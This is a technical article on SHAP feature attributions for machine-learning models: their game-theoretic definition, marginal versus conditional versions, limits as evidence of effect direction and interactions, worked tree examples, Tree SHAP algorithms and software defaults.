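# SHAP values as evidence of the direction of feature effects and interactions: methods and limits

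## What a SHAP value measures, and what "direction of effect" can mean

SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations) is a method for dividing a single prediction of a machine-learning model among the model's inputs, called features. In a model of a patient's risk of death, the features might be age, sex and blood pressure. The model turns each patient's features into one number, and SHAP splits the difference between that number and the model's average prediction into one share per feature. Each share is a SHAP value, which has the same units as the prediction and can be positive or negative. People mostly use SHAP on models too large for a person to read, such as tree ensembles, which add or average the outputs of many decision trees.

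The sign of a share does not always give the direction of the feature's effect. Whether a positive share for blood pressure is evidence that high blood pressure raises the risk depends on how the method calculates the share and on what the reader means by "raises".

In a linear model $f(x)=\beta_0+\beta_1x_1+\dots+\beta_Mx_M$ with independent features, the SHAP value of feature $i$ is $\beta_i(x_i-\mu_i)$, where $\mu_i$ is the feature's average. The coefficient $\beta_i$ describes the whole model, while the SHAP value describes one row of data, and the two can differ in sign. For example, if each extra year of age adds to the predicted risk, a 30-year-old in a group with an average age of 50 still gets a negative SHAP value for age. So even in a linear model, finding the direction of an effect requires comparing SHAP values across rows with different feature values. Most models have no such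 coefficients, so their predictions have to be divided among the features in another way.

### Averaging over orders

The Shapley value comes from cooperative game theory, where Lloyd Shapley introduced it in 1953 as a way to share the proceeds of a joint effort. Chen, Covert and colleagues (2022), in *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions*, use the example of a company whose profit depends on which employees come to work that day. The profit an employee adds depends on who is already there. If the employees arrive one at a time, an employee's Shapley value is the change in profit when that employee arrives, averaged over every possible order of arrival.

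In SHAP, features take the place of the employees, and a feature "arrives" when its value becomes known. Write $v(S)$ for the model's prediction when only the features in the set $S$ are known. Suppose a model predicts a patient's risk from age and blood pressure, and its average prediction is 10%. Knowing age alone moves the prediction to 16%, knowing blood pressure alone moves it to 12%, and knowing both moves it to 22%. If age comes first, each feature gets 6 points. If blood pressure comes first, it gets 2 points and age gets 10. The SHAP values are the averages over the two orders, 8 points for age and 4 for blood pressure, which add up to the 12 points between 10% and 22%.

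For $M$ features, with $N$ the set of all of them, the formula is

$$\phi_i=\sum_{S\subseteq N\setminus\{i\}}\frac{|S|!\,(M-|S|-1)!}{M!}\,\bigl[v(S\cup\{i\})-v(S)\bigr].$$

The bracket is the change in the prediction when feature $i$ becomes known after the features in $S$. The fraction is the proportion of all $M!$ feature orders in which exactly the features in $S$ come before $i$. Those features can be ordered in $|S|!$ ways, and the features after $i$ in $(M-|S|-1)!$ ways. The number of sets doubles with every added feature and passes a billion at 30 features, which is why a fast method for trees later mattered so much.

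Lundberg and Lee (2017) introduced SHAP in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*. They proved that, among explanations consisting of a constant plus one number per feature, only this way of dividing a prediction has three properties. Local accuracy means that the features' shares and the average prediction add up to the prediction being explained. Missingness means that a feature absent from the input gets a share of zero, so it has no effect on rows where every feature has a value. Consistency means that if a feature contributes at least as much in a new model as in the old one, whichever other features are known, its share must not go down.

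Consistency compares two models on the same row, so it doesn't guarantee anything about direction, which involves comparing two values of a feature in the same model.

Other researchers had applied Shapley values to models before 2017. One approach retrained a regression on every subset of the features. Štrumbelj and Kononenko, and later Datta and colleagues, kept a single model and filled in the unknown features by sampling. Lundberg and Lee showed that three existing Shapley methods give explanations of the same additive form as LIME, which fits a small linear model around one prediction, and two methods that trace a neural network's output back to its inputs. The uniqueness result therefore applied to all six, and any method of this form whose values differed from the Shapley values had to violate local accuracy or consistency. Lundberg and Lee also introduced new ways to estimate Shapley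 values, notably Kernel SHAP, which uses a weighted linear regression.

### Predicting with features missing

The uniqueness result settles the division only after someone has chosen the value function $v$, as Sundararajan and Najmi (2019) point out in *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation*. Most trained models can't produce an output from only some of their input features, so $v$ has to specify what replaces the unknown ones. Two versions of $v$ dominate.

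Marginal SHAP draws the unknown features from the data without regard to the known ones:

$$v(S)=\mathbb E\bigl[f(x_S,X_{\bar S})\bigr].$$

Here $x_S$ holds the known values from the row under study, and $X_{\bar S}$ stands for the remaining features, which vary as they do across the data. Conditional SHAP draws the unknown features only from values that go with the known ones:

$$v(S)=\mathbb E\bigl[f(X)\mid X_S=x_S\bigr].$$

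If an 85-year-old's blood pressure is treated as unknown, the marginal version of SHAP averages the model's output over everybody's blood pressure, and the conditional version averages it over the blood pressures of 85-year-olds. Many papers call these versions "interventional" and "observational", respectively.

The two versions agree when the features are independent, since age would then carry no information about blood pressure. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, stress that without independence they generally give different SHAP values. Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, give a simple example. Two features are both 0 half the time and both 1 the other half. The model is $f(x_1,x_2)=x_1$, so it ignores $x_2$. For a row with both features at 1, the prediction is 1 and the average is ½. Marginal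 SHAP credits the whole difference of ½ to $x_1$. Conditional SHAP gives ¼ to each feature, because anyone who knows $x_2$ also knows $x_1$.

Lundberg and Lee defined SHAP with the conditional version and then approximated it with the marginal one by assuming independence, so either can reasonably be called SHAP. *Computing Conditional Shapley Values Using Tabular Foundation Models*, a 2026 paper, calls the conditional version standard, whereas Janzing and colleagues argue that the marginal version is the right one. The marginal version is far easier to compute. The conditional version requires the distribution of the unknown features given the known ones, and few data points match the known values exactly. For example, Chen and colleagues note that hardly anyone is exactly 5.879 feet tall.

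The background sample is the set of rows that supply the stand-in values. To compute marginal SHAP, the software takes each background row in turn, overwrites it with the known values from the row under study, runs the model, and averages the results. The background can be the whole training set, a few hundred rows, or a single row, and the choice affects the SHAP values. Chen and colleagues describe a linear model with gender as one feature and a row of zeros as the background. With men coded as 0, a man's SHAP value for gender is zero. If men are coded as 1 instead, and the model is adjusted so that its predictions stay the same, the value becomes −10. With older men as the background, the SHAP values would address why this patient's risk differs from that of other older men.

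### Three kinds of direction

The "direction" of blood pressure's effect on the risk of death can mean three things, and the answers can all differ, even in sign. It can mean whether the fitted model's output rises or falls as blood pressure increases and the other inputs stay fixed, or whether people with higher blood pressure die more often in the data. It can also mean whether a patient's risk would rise or fall if their blood pressure increased.

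Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020), in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, fitted a linear model of five-year mortality to 25,535 people from an American health survey, using age, income, waist circumference and systolic blood pressure as inputs. In the fitted model, higher blood pressure lowered predicted mortality with age and the other inputs held fixed. The raw association may well run the other way, since blood pressure and mortality both tend to rise with age, and the coefficient is not a reason to raise a patient's blood pressure. Body mass index was not an input, so marginal SHAP gave it no credit, while conditional SHAP gave it some because it is correlated with features the model used.

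Marginal SHAP is therefore closer than conditional SHAP to answering a question about the model. If the model's output never falls when feature $i$ rises, whatever the values of the other features, then the marginal SHAP value of feature $i$ never falls either. This follows from the formula, because raising $x_i$ cannot lower any $v(S\cup\{i\})$ and does not affect $v(S)$. Sundararajan and Najmi call this property demand monotonicity and list it separately from the classical axioms. If the output rises for some combinations of the other features and falls for others, the SHAP value averages over both and the guarantee no longer applies. The argument also fails for conditional SHAP, because changing $x_i$ changes which values of the other features enter the average.

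Marginal SHAP changes the inputs to a model, which Janzing and colleagues distinguish from the real attributes those inputs record. Entering a higher income into a bank's loan model is different from earning more, which might also change the applicant's debts and address.

*Be careful when interpreting predictive models in search of causal insights*, an article by Dillon, LaRiviere, Lundberg and colleagues, uses a simulation to show how far the patterns in a model's predictions can diverge from the true causal effects. They simulated 10,000 customers of a subscription business, so they knew every causal effect, and trained a tree ensemble to predict who would renew. They then plotted each feature's values against its SHAP values in a SHAP dependence plot, with one dot per customer. Customers who reported more bugs had higher predicted renewal, although in the simulation reporting a bug had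 no effect on renewal and running into one made renewal less likely. Larger discounts went with lower predictions, although the true effect of a discount was slightly positive.

Both reversals came from a variable missing from the model's data, the customer's need for the product. Customers with a strong need used the product more, reported more bugs and renewed more often, and the discounts went mainly to customers with little need. Advertising spending also looked helpful in the plots, although it had no effect. It depended on two other features that were in the data, and the model used it as a summary of them. The plots showed the direction of the regional economy's effect correctly, because the economy was unrelated to everything else that drove renewal. None of this made the model a bad predictor. Customers who report bugs do renew more often in these data, and a finance department forecasting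 revenue would want the model to use that relationship.

### Interactions

The same separation applies to claims that two features interact. In a model, an interaction means that the effect on the output of moving one input depends on the value of another. Lundberg, Erion and Lee (2018), in *Consistent Individualized Feature Attribution for Tree Ensembles*, measure it with a difference of differences:

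$$v(S\cup\{i,j\})-v(S\cup\{i\})-v(S\cup\{j\})+v(S).$$

In the example with age and blood pressure, this is $22-16-12+10=4$. Knowing both features raises the prediction by 4 points more than the sum of the increases from knowing each one alone.

A statistical interaction is a pattern in the outcomes themselves, such as a gap in death rates between people with high and low blood pressure that is wider at one age than at another. A causal interaction is a difference in the effect of an intervention, for instance if lowering blood pressure saves more lives among older people than younger people. A flexible model can contain an interaction that reflects only noise in its training data, and a model too simple to represent interactions will miss a real one. Whether a model has an interaction also depends on the scale of its output. Adding 1 to the log-odds of death raises a probability of 50% to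 73%, but a probability of 1% only to about 2.7%, so a model with no interactions in log-odds can have many in probabilities.

The measure also depends on the value function. In Janzing and colleagues' example of two identical features, the conditional version gives an interaction of $1-1-1+\tfrac12=-\tfrac12$, even though the model uses only one of them. The marginal version gives zero.

### Partial dependence

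An older tool for showing direction is the partial dependence plot, which the statistician Jerome Friedman introduced in 2001. To draw one for age, set everybody's age to 40, leave their other features alone, run the model and average the outputs. Then do the same for 41, 42 and so on, and join the averages into a curve. For feature $j$ at the value $z$, the height of the curve is

$$\mathrm{PD}_j(z)=\mathbb E\bigl[f(z,X_{-j})\bigr],$$

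where $X_{-j}$ stands for all the other features. This is just the marginal value function with a single feature known. Hiabu, Meyer and Wright (2022), in *Unifying local and global model explanations by functional decomposition*, work out the exact link to SHAP. A feature's marginal SHAP value equals its partial dependence minus the average prediction, plus half of every two-way interaction it takes part in, a third of every three-way interaction, and so on. In an additive model, one whose output is a sum of functions of single features, the interaction terms vanish and the two methods trace the same curve at different heights.

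The curve, like marginal SHAP, describes the model. *Why You Should Not Trust Interpretations in Machine Learning* (2024) notes that the curve estimates a causal effect only if the other features meet the back-door criterion, which roughly requires them to account for every common cause of the feature and the outcome without being consequences of the feature. The curve can also hide interactions, as *Peeking Inside the Black Box* (2013) warns. If the output rises with age for half the patients and falls for the rest, the average can be flat.

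Hiabu and colleagues give a case in which the partial dependence curve and the SHAP value differ about a feature's effect. The model is $f(x_1,x_2)=x_1+x_2+2x_1x_2$, and both features have mean 0 and variance 1, with a correlation of 0.3. The partial dependence of $x_1$ is a straight line with slope 1. But in the row with $x_1=1$ and $x_2=-0.7$, the marginal SHAP value of $x_1$ is zero, because the contribution of 0.4 from $x_1$ alone is cancelled by −0.4 from its half of the interaction. Increasing $x_1$ in that row while holding $x_2$ fixed lowers the output, since the slope there is $1+2\times(-0.7)=-0.4$.

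## A fever-and-cough risk tree: how SHAP and interaction values are computed for trees

Lundberg and colleagues explained their method for trees using two decision trees that predict the risk of a disease from only two features, fever and cough. Both trees are small enough to work out by hand. A decision tree sends a row of data through a series of yes-or-no splits until the row reaches a leaf, which holds the prediction.

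In Model A, the risk is 80 for a patient with both fever and cough and 0 for everyone else. The tree splits on fever first and then on cough. Model B is the same except that a cough adds 10, so the risk is 90 with both symptoms, 10 with a cough alone and 0 without a cough. Its tree splits on cough first. A quarter of the training rows fall in each leaf, so the average prediction is 20 in Model A and 25 in Model B. This equal split also makes fever and cough independent, so marginal and conditional SHAP agree for these trees.

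### SHAP values by hand

Model A predicts 80 for a patient with both symptoms. With neither symptom known, the prediction is the average, 20. Half of the patients with a fever also have a cough, so if only the fever is known, the prediction is the average of 80 and 0, which is 40. It is also 40 if only the cough is known. If fever comes first, fever gets 20 points and cough gets 40. If cough comes first, the numbers swap. Each symptom's SHAP value is its average over the two orders, 30, and the two values add up to the 60 points between 20 and 80.

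In Model B, the prediction starts at 25. Knowing only the fever moves it to 45 (the average of 90 and 0), knowing only the cough moves it to 50 (the average of 90 and 10), and knowing both moves it to 90. Cough therefore gets 25 points if it comes first and 45 if it comes second, for an average of 35. Fever gets 20 if it comes first and 40 if it comes second, for an average of 30. The two averages add up to 65, the difference between 25 and 90.

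Only cough's SHAP value changed because Model B is Model A plus a small model that outputs 10 for anyone with a cough and 0 for anyone else. When models are added together, their SHAP values add too. The small model's average output is 5, so it adds 5 points to cough's SHAP value for a patient with a cough and nothing to fever's. The same rule lets software explain an ensemble of thousands of trees by computing SHAP values for each tree and adding them.

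### Why the older importance measures get the ranking wrong

Before SHAP, most users of tree ensembles ranked features by gain, which goes back to Breiman and colleagues in 1984. A feature's gain is the total amount by which splits on that feature reduce the model's error. Lundberg and Lee (2017) use the same two trees in an earlier paper, *Consistent feature attribution for tree ensembles*, where they measure error as mean squared error and assume that the trees predict every row perfectly.

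In Model A, the mean squared error before any split is 1,200. The split on fever lowers it to 800 and the splits on cough lower it to 0, so fever has a gain of 400 and cough has a gain of 800. In Model B, the error starts at 1,425. The split on cough lowers it to 800 and the splits on fever lower it to 0, so cough has a gain of 625 and fever has a gain of 800. Cough matters more in Model B than in Model A, but its gain is lower and it ranks below fever.

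Counting splits fails in the same way. Each tree has one split at the top and two below it, so cough has two splits in Model A and one in Model B. (One of the lower splits seems pointless, since it separates two leaves with a risk of 0. Lundberg and colleagues rounded off a small difference between those leaves.)

Gain and split counts describe a whole model. In 2014, the programmer Ando Saabas proposed a method for single predictions that follows one row down the tree and credits each change in the average prediction to the feature at that split. For the patient with both symptoms in Model A, the average rises from 20 to 40 at the fever split and then to 80 at the cough split, so fever gets 20 and cough gets 40. In Model B, it rises from 25 to 50 at the cough split and then to 90 at the fever split, so cough gets 25 and fever gets 40. Cough therefore gets 15 points less credit in Model B,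 even though Model B gives it more weight.

| Measure | Fever, Model A | Cough, Model A | Fever, Model B | Cough, Model B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SHAP value, both symptoms present | 30 | 30 | 30 | 35 |
| Saabas value, both symptoms present | 20 | 40 | 40 | 25 |
| Average size of SHAP value, all rows | 20 | 20 | 20 | 25 |
| Gain | 400 | 800 | 800 | 625 |
| Number of splits | 1 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| Rise in error after shuffling the feature | 1,600 | 1,600 | 1,600 | 2,050 |

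The Saabas method divides credit wrongly because it adds the features in only one order, from the top split of the tree to the bottom. The risk in these models comes mostly from having both symptoms together, so the symptom added second gets more credit. Algorithms that grow trees usually put the most useful split at the top. In Model B that split is on cough, which reduces the error by 625, compared with 400 for a first split on fever. Cough's stronger effect therefore puts it at the top, where it gets less credit. SHAP avoids this problem by averaging over both orders.

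Permutation importance, which shuffles a feature's values across the rows and measures the rise in error, also ranks cough first in Model B. But permutation importance, gain and split counts measure only how much a feature matters, not the direction of its effect. So the Saabas method was the only tree-specific method besides SHAP that showed which way a feature pushed a prediction.

Lundberg and colleagues also compared these methods on a larger model, trained on 11,712 tweets about airlines to predict sentiment from 1,686 features that recorded which words appeared. For each of another 2,928 tweets, they found the feature with the most negative attribution, replaced its value with the value from a random training tweet, and ran the model again. If the feature had been lowering the prediction, the output should have gone up. The total increase was largest when they chose the features by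 SHAP value. With gain, permutation and split counts, they had to use the same feature for every tweet, which was the word "thank" for gain and permutation and the word "to" for split counts. The result is good evidence that SHAP finds influential features better than the Saabas method does, but weaker evidence that SHAP is right in some independent sense, because replacing one word without regard to the rest of the tweet is close to what SHAP itself does with unknown features.

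They also asked whether people would divide the credit as SHAP does. They showed Model A's tree to 34 workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, without selecting them for knowledge of machine learning. They told the participants that finding a cough and a fever had raised a person's risk from 20 to 80, and asked them to divide the 60 points as they thought best. The most common answer was 30 points each, which matches SHAP. Fewer gave more to fever, the first split, and fewer still gave more to cough, as the Saabas method does.

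This is modest support for the claim that people's intuitions match SHAP, because the two symptoms play identical roles in Model A, and any rule that treats identical features alike would give 30 and 30. Model B, or a patient with only one symptom, would have been a harder test.

### Interaction values and main effects

A SHAP value mixes what a feature contributes on its own with what it contributes together with other features. To separate the two, Lundberg and colleagues start from the difference of differences introduced earlier, written here as $\nabla_{ij}(S)$ for features $i$ and $j$ when the features in $S$ are already known. The SHAP interaction value is half of its weighted average,

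$$\Phi_{i,j}=\frac12\sum_{S}w_S\,\nabla_{ij}(S),\qquad w_S=\frac{|S|!\,(M-2-|S|)!}{(M-1)!},$$

where $S$ runs over every set that contains neither $i$ nor $j$. Each feature of the pair gets one half, so $\Phi_{i,j}=\Phi_{j,i}$ and the whole interaction is $\Phi_{i,j}+\Phi_{j,i}$. A feature's SHAP main effect is what remains of its SHAP value:

$$\Phi_{i,i}=\phi_i-\sum_{j\neq i}\Phi_{i,j}.$$

With only two features, $S$ can only be the empty set. For the patient with both symptoms in Model A, the difference of differences is $80-40-40+20=20$, so the interaction value is 10 for each symptom and each main effect is $30-10=20$. The results form a matrix, with the main effects on the diagonal:

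$$\begin{pmatrix}\Phi_{\text{fever},\text{fever}} & \Phi_{\text{fever},\text{cough}}\\ \Phi_{\text{cough},\text{fever}} & \Phi_{\text{cough},\text{cough}}\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}20&10\\10&20\end{pmatrix}.$$

Each row adds up to the SHAP value of one symptom, 30, and the four entries add up to 60.

In Model B the difference of differences is $90-45-50+25$, which is still 20. The interaction values stay at 10, fever's main effect stays at 20, and cough's main effect rises to 25. The matrix therefore correctly assigns the added effect of cough to cough's main effect, since the extra 10 points don't depend on fever. In models with three or more features, an interaction value for two features can also include part of a three-way interaction, but that ambiguity doesn't arise here because there are only two features.

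Fever has a main effect in Model A, even though fever without a cough adds no risk, because the main effect is relative to the average patient. Half of all patients have a cough, so learning that a patient has a fever raises the expected risk from 20 to 40.

### A fever that changes nothing

For a patient with a fever and no cough, Model A predicts a risk of 0, and it would still predict 0 without the fever. The SHAP value of fever is nevertheless +10.

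If fever comes first, the prediction goes from 20 to 40, and fever gets 20 points. If the absence of a cough comes first, the prediction drops to 0 and the fever then adds nothing. The average is 10. The absence of a cough gets −30, and the two values add up to the −20 points between the average prediction and 0. The interaction matrix is

$$\begin{pmatrix}20&-10\\-10&-20\end{pmatrix}.$$

The whole interaction is −20, which exactly cancels fever's main effect of 20. But SHAP assigns half of the interaction to cough, so fever's SHAP value includes only half of the cancellation.

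The same halving affects every patient in Model A:

| Patient | Predicted risk | SHAP value of fever | SHAP value of cough |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fever and cough | 80 | +30 | +30 |
| Fever only | 0 | +10 | −30 |
| Cough only | 0 | −30 | +10 |
| Neither | 0 | −10 | −10 |

Among patients with a cough, fever raises the model's output by 80, but fever's SHAP value rises by only 60, from −30 to +30. Among patients without a cough, fever has no effect on the output, but its SHAP value rises by 20, from −10 to +10. Both measures average 40 over the two groups. A SHAP dependence plot of this model would therefore show the correct average effect of fever and a larger effect with a cough. However, it would understate the difference between the groups and suggest that fever has a small effect in patients without a cough, when it has none.

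If a doctor hasn't yet asked about a cough, learning that the patient has a fever raises the expected risk. The SHAP value of +10 averages this effect with the effect of learning about the fever after asking about the cough. It doesn't show how this patient's predicted risk would change without the fever. In this example, the full interaction matrix can show that. Giving fever the entire interaction yields $20-10-10=0$, so the predicted risk would not change.

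### How Tree SHAP handles all the sets at once

For two features, four values of $v(S)$ are enough to compute the SHAP values. For larger models, Lundberg and colleagues needed a way to estimate $v(S)$ from a tree, and then a way to avoid estimating it for every set.

The estimate starts at the top of the tree with a weight of 1. At a split on a known feature, it follows the patient's branch. At a split on an unknown feature, it follows both branches and multiplies the weight on each by the share of training rows that went that way. It then multiplies each leaf's prediction by the weight that reached it and adds up the results. For the patient with both symptoms in Model A, with only the cough known, a weight of ½ goes down each side of the fever split. Both halves then follow the cough branch, one to a risk of 0 and the other to a risk of 80, so the total is 40, as before.

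This method, path-dependent Tree SHAP, doesn't need a background sample because the tree already stores the number of training rows on each branch. However, the shares of rows on each branch only roughly estimate the other features. If the tree splits on fever first, the estimate uses the share of all patients who have a fever, even if the patient has a cough and most people with a cough have a fever. If it splits on cough first, the estimate uses the share among people with a cough, so the answer can depend on the layout of the tree. Chen and colleagues therefore describe the method as a biased estimate of conditional SHAP that has no sampling noise. In Models A and B, the symptoms are independent and the estimate is exact.

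Repeating the walk for every set of features takes $O(TL2^M)$ time for $T$ trees with up to $L$ leaves each and $M$ features. The $O$ means the time grows in proportion to the expression in brackets. *Explainable AI for Trees* (2019), a later account of the algorithm, gives the time as $O(TLM2^M)$ for all $M$ features.

The fast algorithm walks down the tree once and keeps track of all the sets together. It can do this because a leaf's contribution to $v(S)$ is a simple product. Let $u$ be the prediction at the leaf. For each feature $i$ on the path to the leaf, let $o_i$ be 1 if the patient passes every split on that feature and 0 otherwise. Let $z_i$ be the share of training rows that stay on the path at those splits. The contribution of the leaf to $v(S)$ is $u$ times $o_i$ for every known feature on the path and $z_i$ for every unknown one. If the path has $d$ different features, the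 leaf's contribution to the SHAP value of feature $i$ is

$$u\,(o_i-z_i)\sum_{S}\frac{|S|!\,(d-|S|-1)!}{d!}\prod_{j\in S}o_j\prod_{j\notin S}z_j,$$

where $S$ runs over the sets of other features on the path and $j$ never equals $i$. Features that aren't on the path drop out entirely.

Tree SHAP keeps a separate running total of the products for each set size, because the weight on each product depends on the size of its set. On a path with three features, for example, the weights are 1/3 for the empty set, 1/6 for each set of one feature and 1/3 for the set of two. If the algorithm added products from sets of different sizes together, it could no longer give them the right weights.

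A routine called EXTEND updates these totals when the path reaches a new feature. Each existing set produces two sets, one without the new feature and one with it. EXTEND multiplies the totals by $z$ for the sets without it and by $o$ for the sets with it, and assigns the latter totals to sets one feature larger. A routine called UNWIND reverses this and can remove any feature from the totals, regardless of the order in which EXTEND added them.

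For the patient with both symptoms in Model A, only the leaf with a risk of 80 matters, since the other leaves are 0. The calculation goes as follows:

1. Start with a total of 1 for the empty set.
2. EXTEND with fever, where $z=\tfrac12$ and $o=1$. The totals are ½ for the empty set and 1 for sets of one feature.
3. EXTEND with cough, which has the same $z$ and $o$. The totals are ¼ for size zero, 1 for size one and 1 for size two.
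4. At the leaf, UNWIND fever. This leaves the totals for cough alone, ½ and 1.
5. Weight each of them by ½ and add them up, which gives ¾. Multiply by $o-z=\tfrac12$ for fever and by the prediction of 80. The result is 30.

If the patient has no cough, $o$ is 0 for cough and the totals in step 4 become ½ and 0. Their weighted sum is ¼, and the result is the +10 from before. (In the published algorithm, the totals carry their Shapley weights from the start, which gives the same answer.)

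The algorithm also uses UNWIND when a path splits on the same feature twice, for instance on age at 40 and again at 60. Age is either known or unknown, so it must count as one feature. At the second split, the algorithm unwinds the old entry for age, combines the two shares and extends the path with a single new entry.

At each leaf, Tree SHAP performs one UNWIND for each feature on the path, and each UNWIND takes time proportional to the length of the path. The running time is therefore $O(TLD^2)$, where $D$ is the maximum depth of a tree. For 1,000 trees of depth 10 and 100 features, $D^2$ is 100, whereas $2^M$ is about $1.3 \times 10^{30}$. Lundberg and colleagues report that explaining one prediction of such a model took 0.08 seconds.

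Tree SHAP can also compute interaction values. The total interaction between features $i$ and $j$ is feature $i$'s SHAP value with $j$ fixed as known minus its SHAP value with $j$ fixed as unknown, and $\Phi_{i,j}$ is half of that difference. Computing these values requires running Tree SHAP twice for each feature $j$, which takes $O(TMLD^2)$ time in total. With 100 features, this takes on the order of a hundred times as long as computing the SHAP values alone.

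### Faster versions

Yu, Xu and colleagues (2022), in *Linear TreeShap*, removed one factor of $D$, so that explaining one row with one tree takes $O(LD)$ instead of $O(LD^2)$. They treat the totals for the different set sizes as the coefficients of a polynomial. For the leaf with a risk of 80 in Model A, the polynomial is

$$\left(\tfrac12+y\right)\left(\tfrac12+y\right)=\tfrac14+y+y^2,$$

and its coefficients are the three totals from step 3. EXTEND then amounts to multiplying by a factor, and UNWIND to dividing by one. Leaves on the same side of a split have factors in common, so the algorithm adds up their polynomials first and divides once per branch, where Tree SHAP divides for every feature at every leaf. An older rival, Fast TreeSHAP v2, matches this speed for each row, but only after a preparatory step whose cost grows exponentially with the depth of the tree. Linear TreeShap needs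 no such step and no more memory than Tree SHAP.

Mohammadi, Reznikov and colleagues (2026) point out in *QuadraSHAP* that recovering the coefficients in the polynomial approach can magnify rounding errors. They and two other groups avoid the coefficients by calculating each SHAP value as an average. Suppose that each of the other features is known with probability $p$. For the patient with both symptoms in Model A, learning about the fever adds 20 points if the cough is unknown and 40 if it is known, so on average it adds $20+20p$. Averaging this over all values of $p$ from 0 to 1 gives the SHAP value, 30. For any tree, the expression in $p$ is a polynomial, and a standard technique called Gauss-Legendre quadrature finds its exact average from its values at a few fixed points. In this example, one point is enough, $p=\tfrac12$.

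Li, Yu and Low (2026), in *TreeGrad-Ranker*, used this technique to compute SHAP values for trees. Wettenstein, Mitchell and Yu (2026), in *Quadrature-TreeSHAP*, extended it to interaction values. They always use eight points. This is exact in principle for paths with up to 16 different features, and in their experiments it reached the limit of single-precision arithmetic even in very deep trees. Across 12 benchmark models, their program calculated SHAP values 1.06 to 10.59 times as fast as Tree SHAP on an ordinary processor, and pairwise interaction values 3.8 to 58 times as fast.

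XGBoost, a widely used library for tree ensembles, adopted this algorithm in June 2026, according to its release notes for version 3.3.0 (2026). The SHAP package uses XGBoost's own code whenever it calculates path-dependent values for XGBoost models, so many people will use the algorithm without knowing it.

QuadraSHAP does the same calculation for trees as the other two methods but also covers other models whose output is a product, or a sum of products, with one factor per feature. It can calculate in advance how many points it needs for a chosen accuracy. For a survival model with 396,065 features, Mohammadi and colleagues cut the time for one explanation from 311 to 0.36 seconds by allowing an error of up to one millionth. For trees, all these methods return the same path-dependent values as the 2018 algorithm, apart from rounding, so a faster calculation doesn't make the values better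 evidence of direction.

### Comparing a patient with one background row at a time

Marginal SHAP requires a different algorithm because it does not use the shares stored in the tree. The program calculates a separate set of SHAP values against each background row. In each of these calculations, $v(S)$ is the model's output for a single row that combines values from the patient and the background row. The program then averages the sets of SHAP values.

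Model A has four kinds of background row, and these are the comparisons for two of the patients from before:

| Background row | Fever and cough: fever's share | Fever and cough: cough's share | Fever only: fever's share | Fever only: cough's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fever and cough | 0 | 0 | 0 | −80 |
| Fever only | 0 | 80 | 0 | 0 |
| Cough only | 80 | 0 | 40 | −40 |
| Neither | 40 | 40 | 0 | 0 |
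| Average | 30 | 30 | 10 | −30 |

The averages match the earlier SHAP values, and the table shows that the puzzling +10 for fever comes entirely from the comparison with a person who has a cough and no fever. Both that person and the patient have a risk of 0. But if fever changes first, the mixed row has both symptoms and a risk of 80, and changing cough then returns the risk to 0. Averaged over the two orders, fever gets +40 and cough gets −40, even though the model's output is the same for both people. The patient's SHAP value for fever therefore depends on the model's output for a mixed row that describes neither person.

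With many features, there would be too many mixed rows to run through the model. Laberge and Pequignot (2022), in *Understanding Interventional TreeSHAP*, prove that the program can get the same answer by following the patient and the background row down the tree together. If both take the same branch at a split, the program follows that branch. If they take different branches, it follows both and records, for each branch, which row the feature must come from. If they take different branches on a feature that already has such a record, the program follows only the recorded row's branch, because a mixed row can't have two values for one feature.

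Suppose the program reaches a leaf with a prediction of $u$, with $a$ features that must come from the patient and $b$ that must come from the background row. Among all the ways of assigning those $a+b$ features, exactly one leads to this leaf. The Shapley formula then collapses to a single term. Each of the $a$ features gets

$$\frac{(a-1)!\,b!}{(a+b)!}\,u,$$

and each of the $b$ features gets

$$-\frac{a!\,(b-1)!}{(a+b)!}\,u.$$

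We compare the patient who has both symptoms with somebody who has neither. At the leaf with a risk of 80, both features must come from the patient, so $a=2$ and $b=0$, and each symptom gets half of 80, as in the table.

The values are exact for the chosen background sample. Computing them for one background row takes time proportional to the number of splits and leaves in the trees, with no extra factor for their depth. The total time is proportional to the number of background rows, so 1,000 rows take ten times as long as 100. The running time of path-dependent Tree SHAP doesn't depend on the number of background rows, which is one reason it is popular. Wettenstein and colleagues call it the most widely used version.

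### What the software does by default

According to the current SHAP documentation, the package's default setting for trees since version 0.47 has been "auto", which computes marginal SHAP if the user supplies background rows and path-dependent Tree SHAP if not. The documentation recommends 100 to 1,000 random background rows. Before version 0.47, the default was marginal SHAP. Two people using the default settings can therefore get different SHAP values for the same model, and if a paper mentions only the package's TreeExplainer, it is unclear which version of SHAP produced its plots.

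shapiq, another Python package, uses the path-dependent version by default and can calculate interaction values with either version. The SHAP package also still offers the Saabas method under an option called "approximate". Its documentation warns that the method puts too much weight on lower splits, as it did on cough in Model A.

For an XGBoost model that predicts a yes-or-no outcome, the SHAP package explains the log-odds by default. This matters for interactions, which depend on the scale of the output. The package can also explain probabilities, but only with marginal SHAP, so path-dependent values for such a model are in log-odds.

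## A model of mortality in 14,407 Americans: the trends and interactions SHAP is said to show

Lundberg and colleagues base their main argument for reading trends and interactions from SHAP plots on a model of how soon people die. The model appears in their 2019 preprint, *Explainable AI for Trees*, and in the version they published in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in January 2020, *From Local Explanations to Global Understanding with Explainable AI for Trees*.

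The data come from NHANES I, a health survey in which US government staff examined a sample of the population in the early 1970s. A follow-up study later traced 14,407 of the participants, who were aged 25 to 74 when examined. About one in three of them (4,785) had a recorded death before 1992. The model uses 79 features from the examination, including age, sex, blood pressure and laboratory tests.

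For everyone else, the date of death is unknown, so Lundberg and colleagues trained a survival model, which can learn from people who were still alive when the study lost sight of them. They used XGBoost to fit a tree ensemble $f$ in a Cox proportional hazards model,

$$h(t\mid x)=h_0(t)\,e^{f(x)}.$$

Here $h(t\mid x)$ is the death rate at time $t$ among people with features $x$ who are still alive, and $h_0(t)$ is a baseline rate that everyone shares. For each death, training compares the output $f$ for the person who died with the outputs for everyone still under observation at that moment, and adjusts the trees to raise the first relative to the others. These comparisons include survivors for as long as the study followed them.

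SHAP divides $f$, which is the logarithm of a relative death rate. A SHAP value of +0.7 corresponds to a doubling of the death rate, because $e^{0.7}$ is about 2. Since the exponential function always increases, a change that raises $f$ also raises the death rate.

A second model predicts whether patients with chronic kidney disease will progress to end-stage disease within four years. It uses 333 features from 10,745 visits by 3,939 patients.

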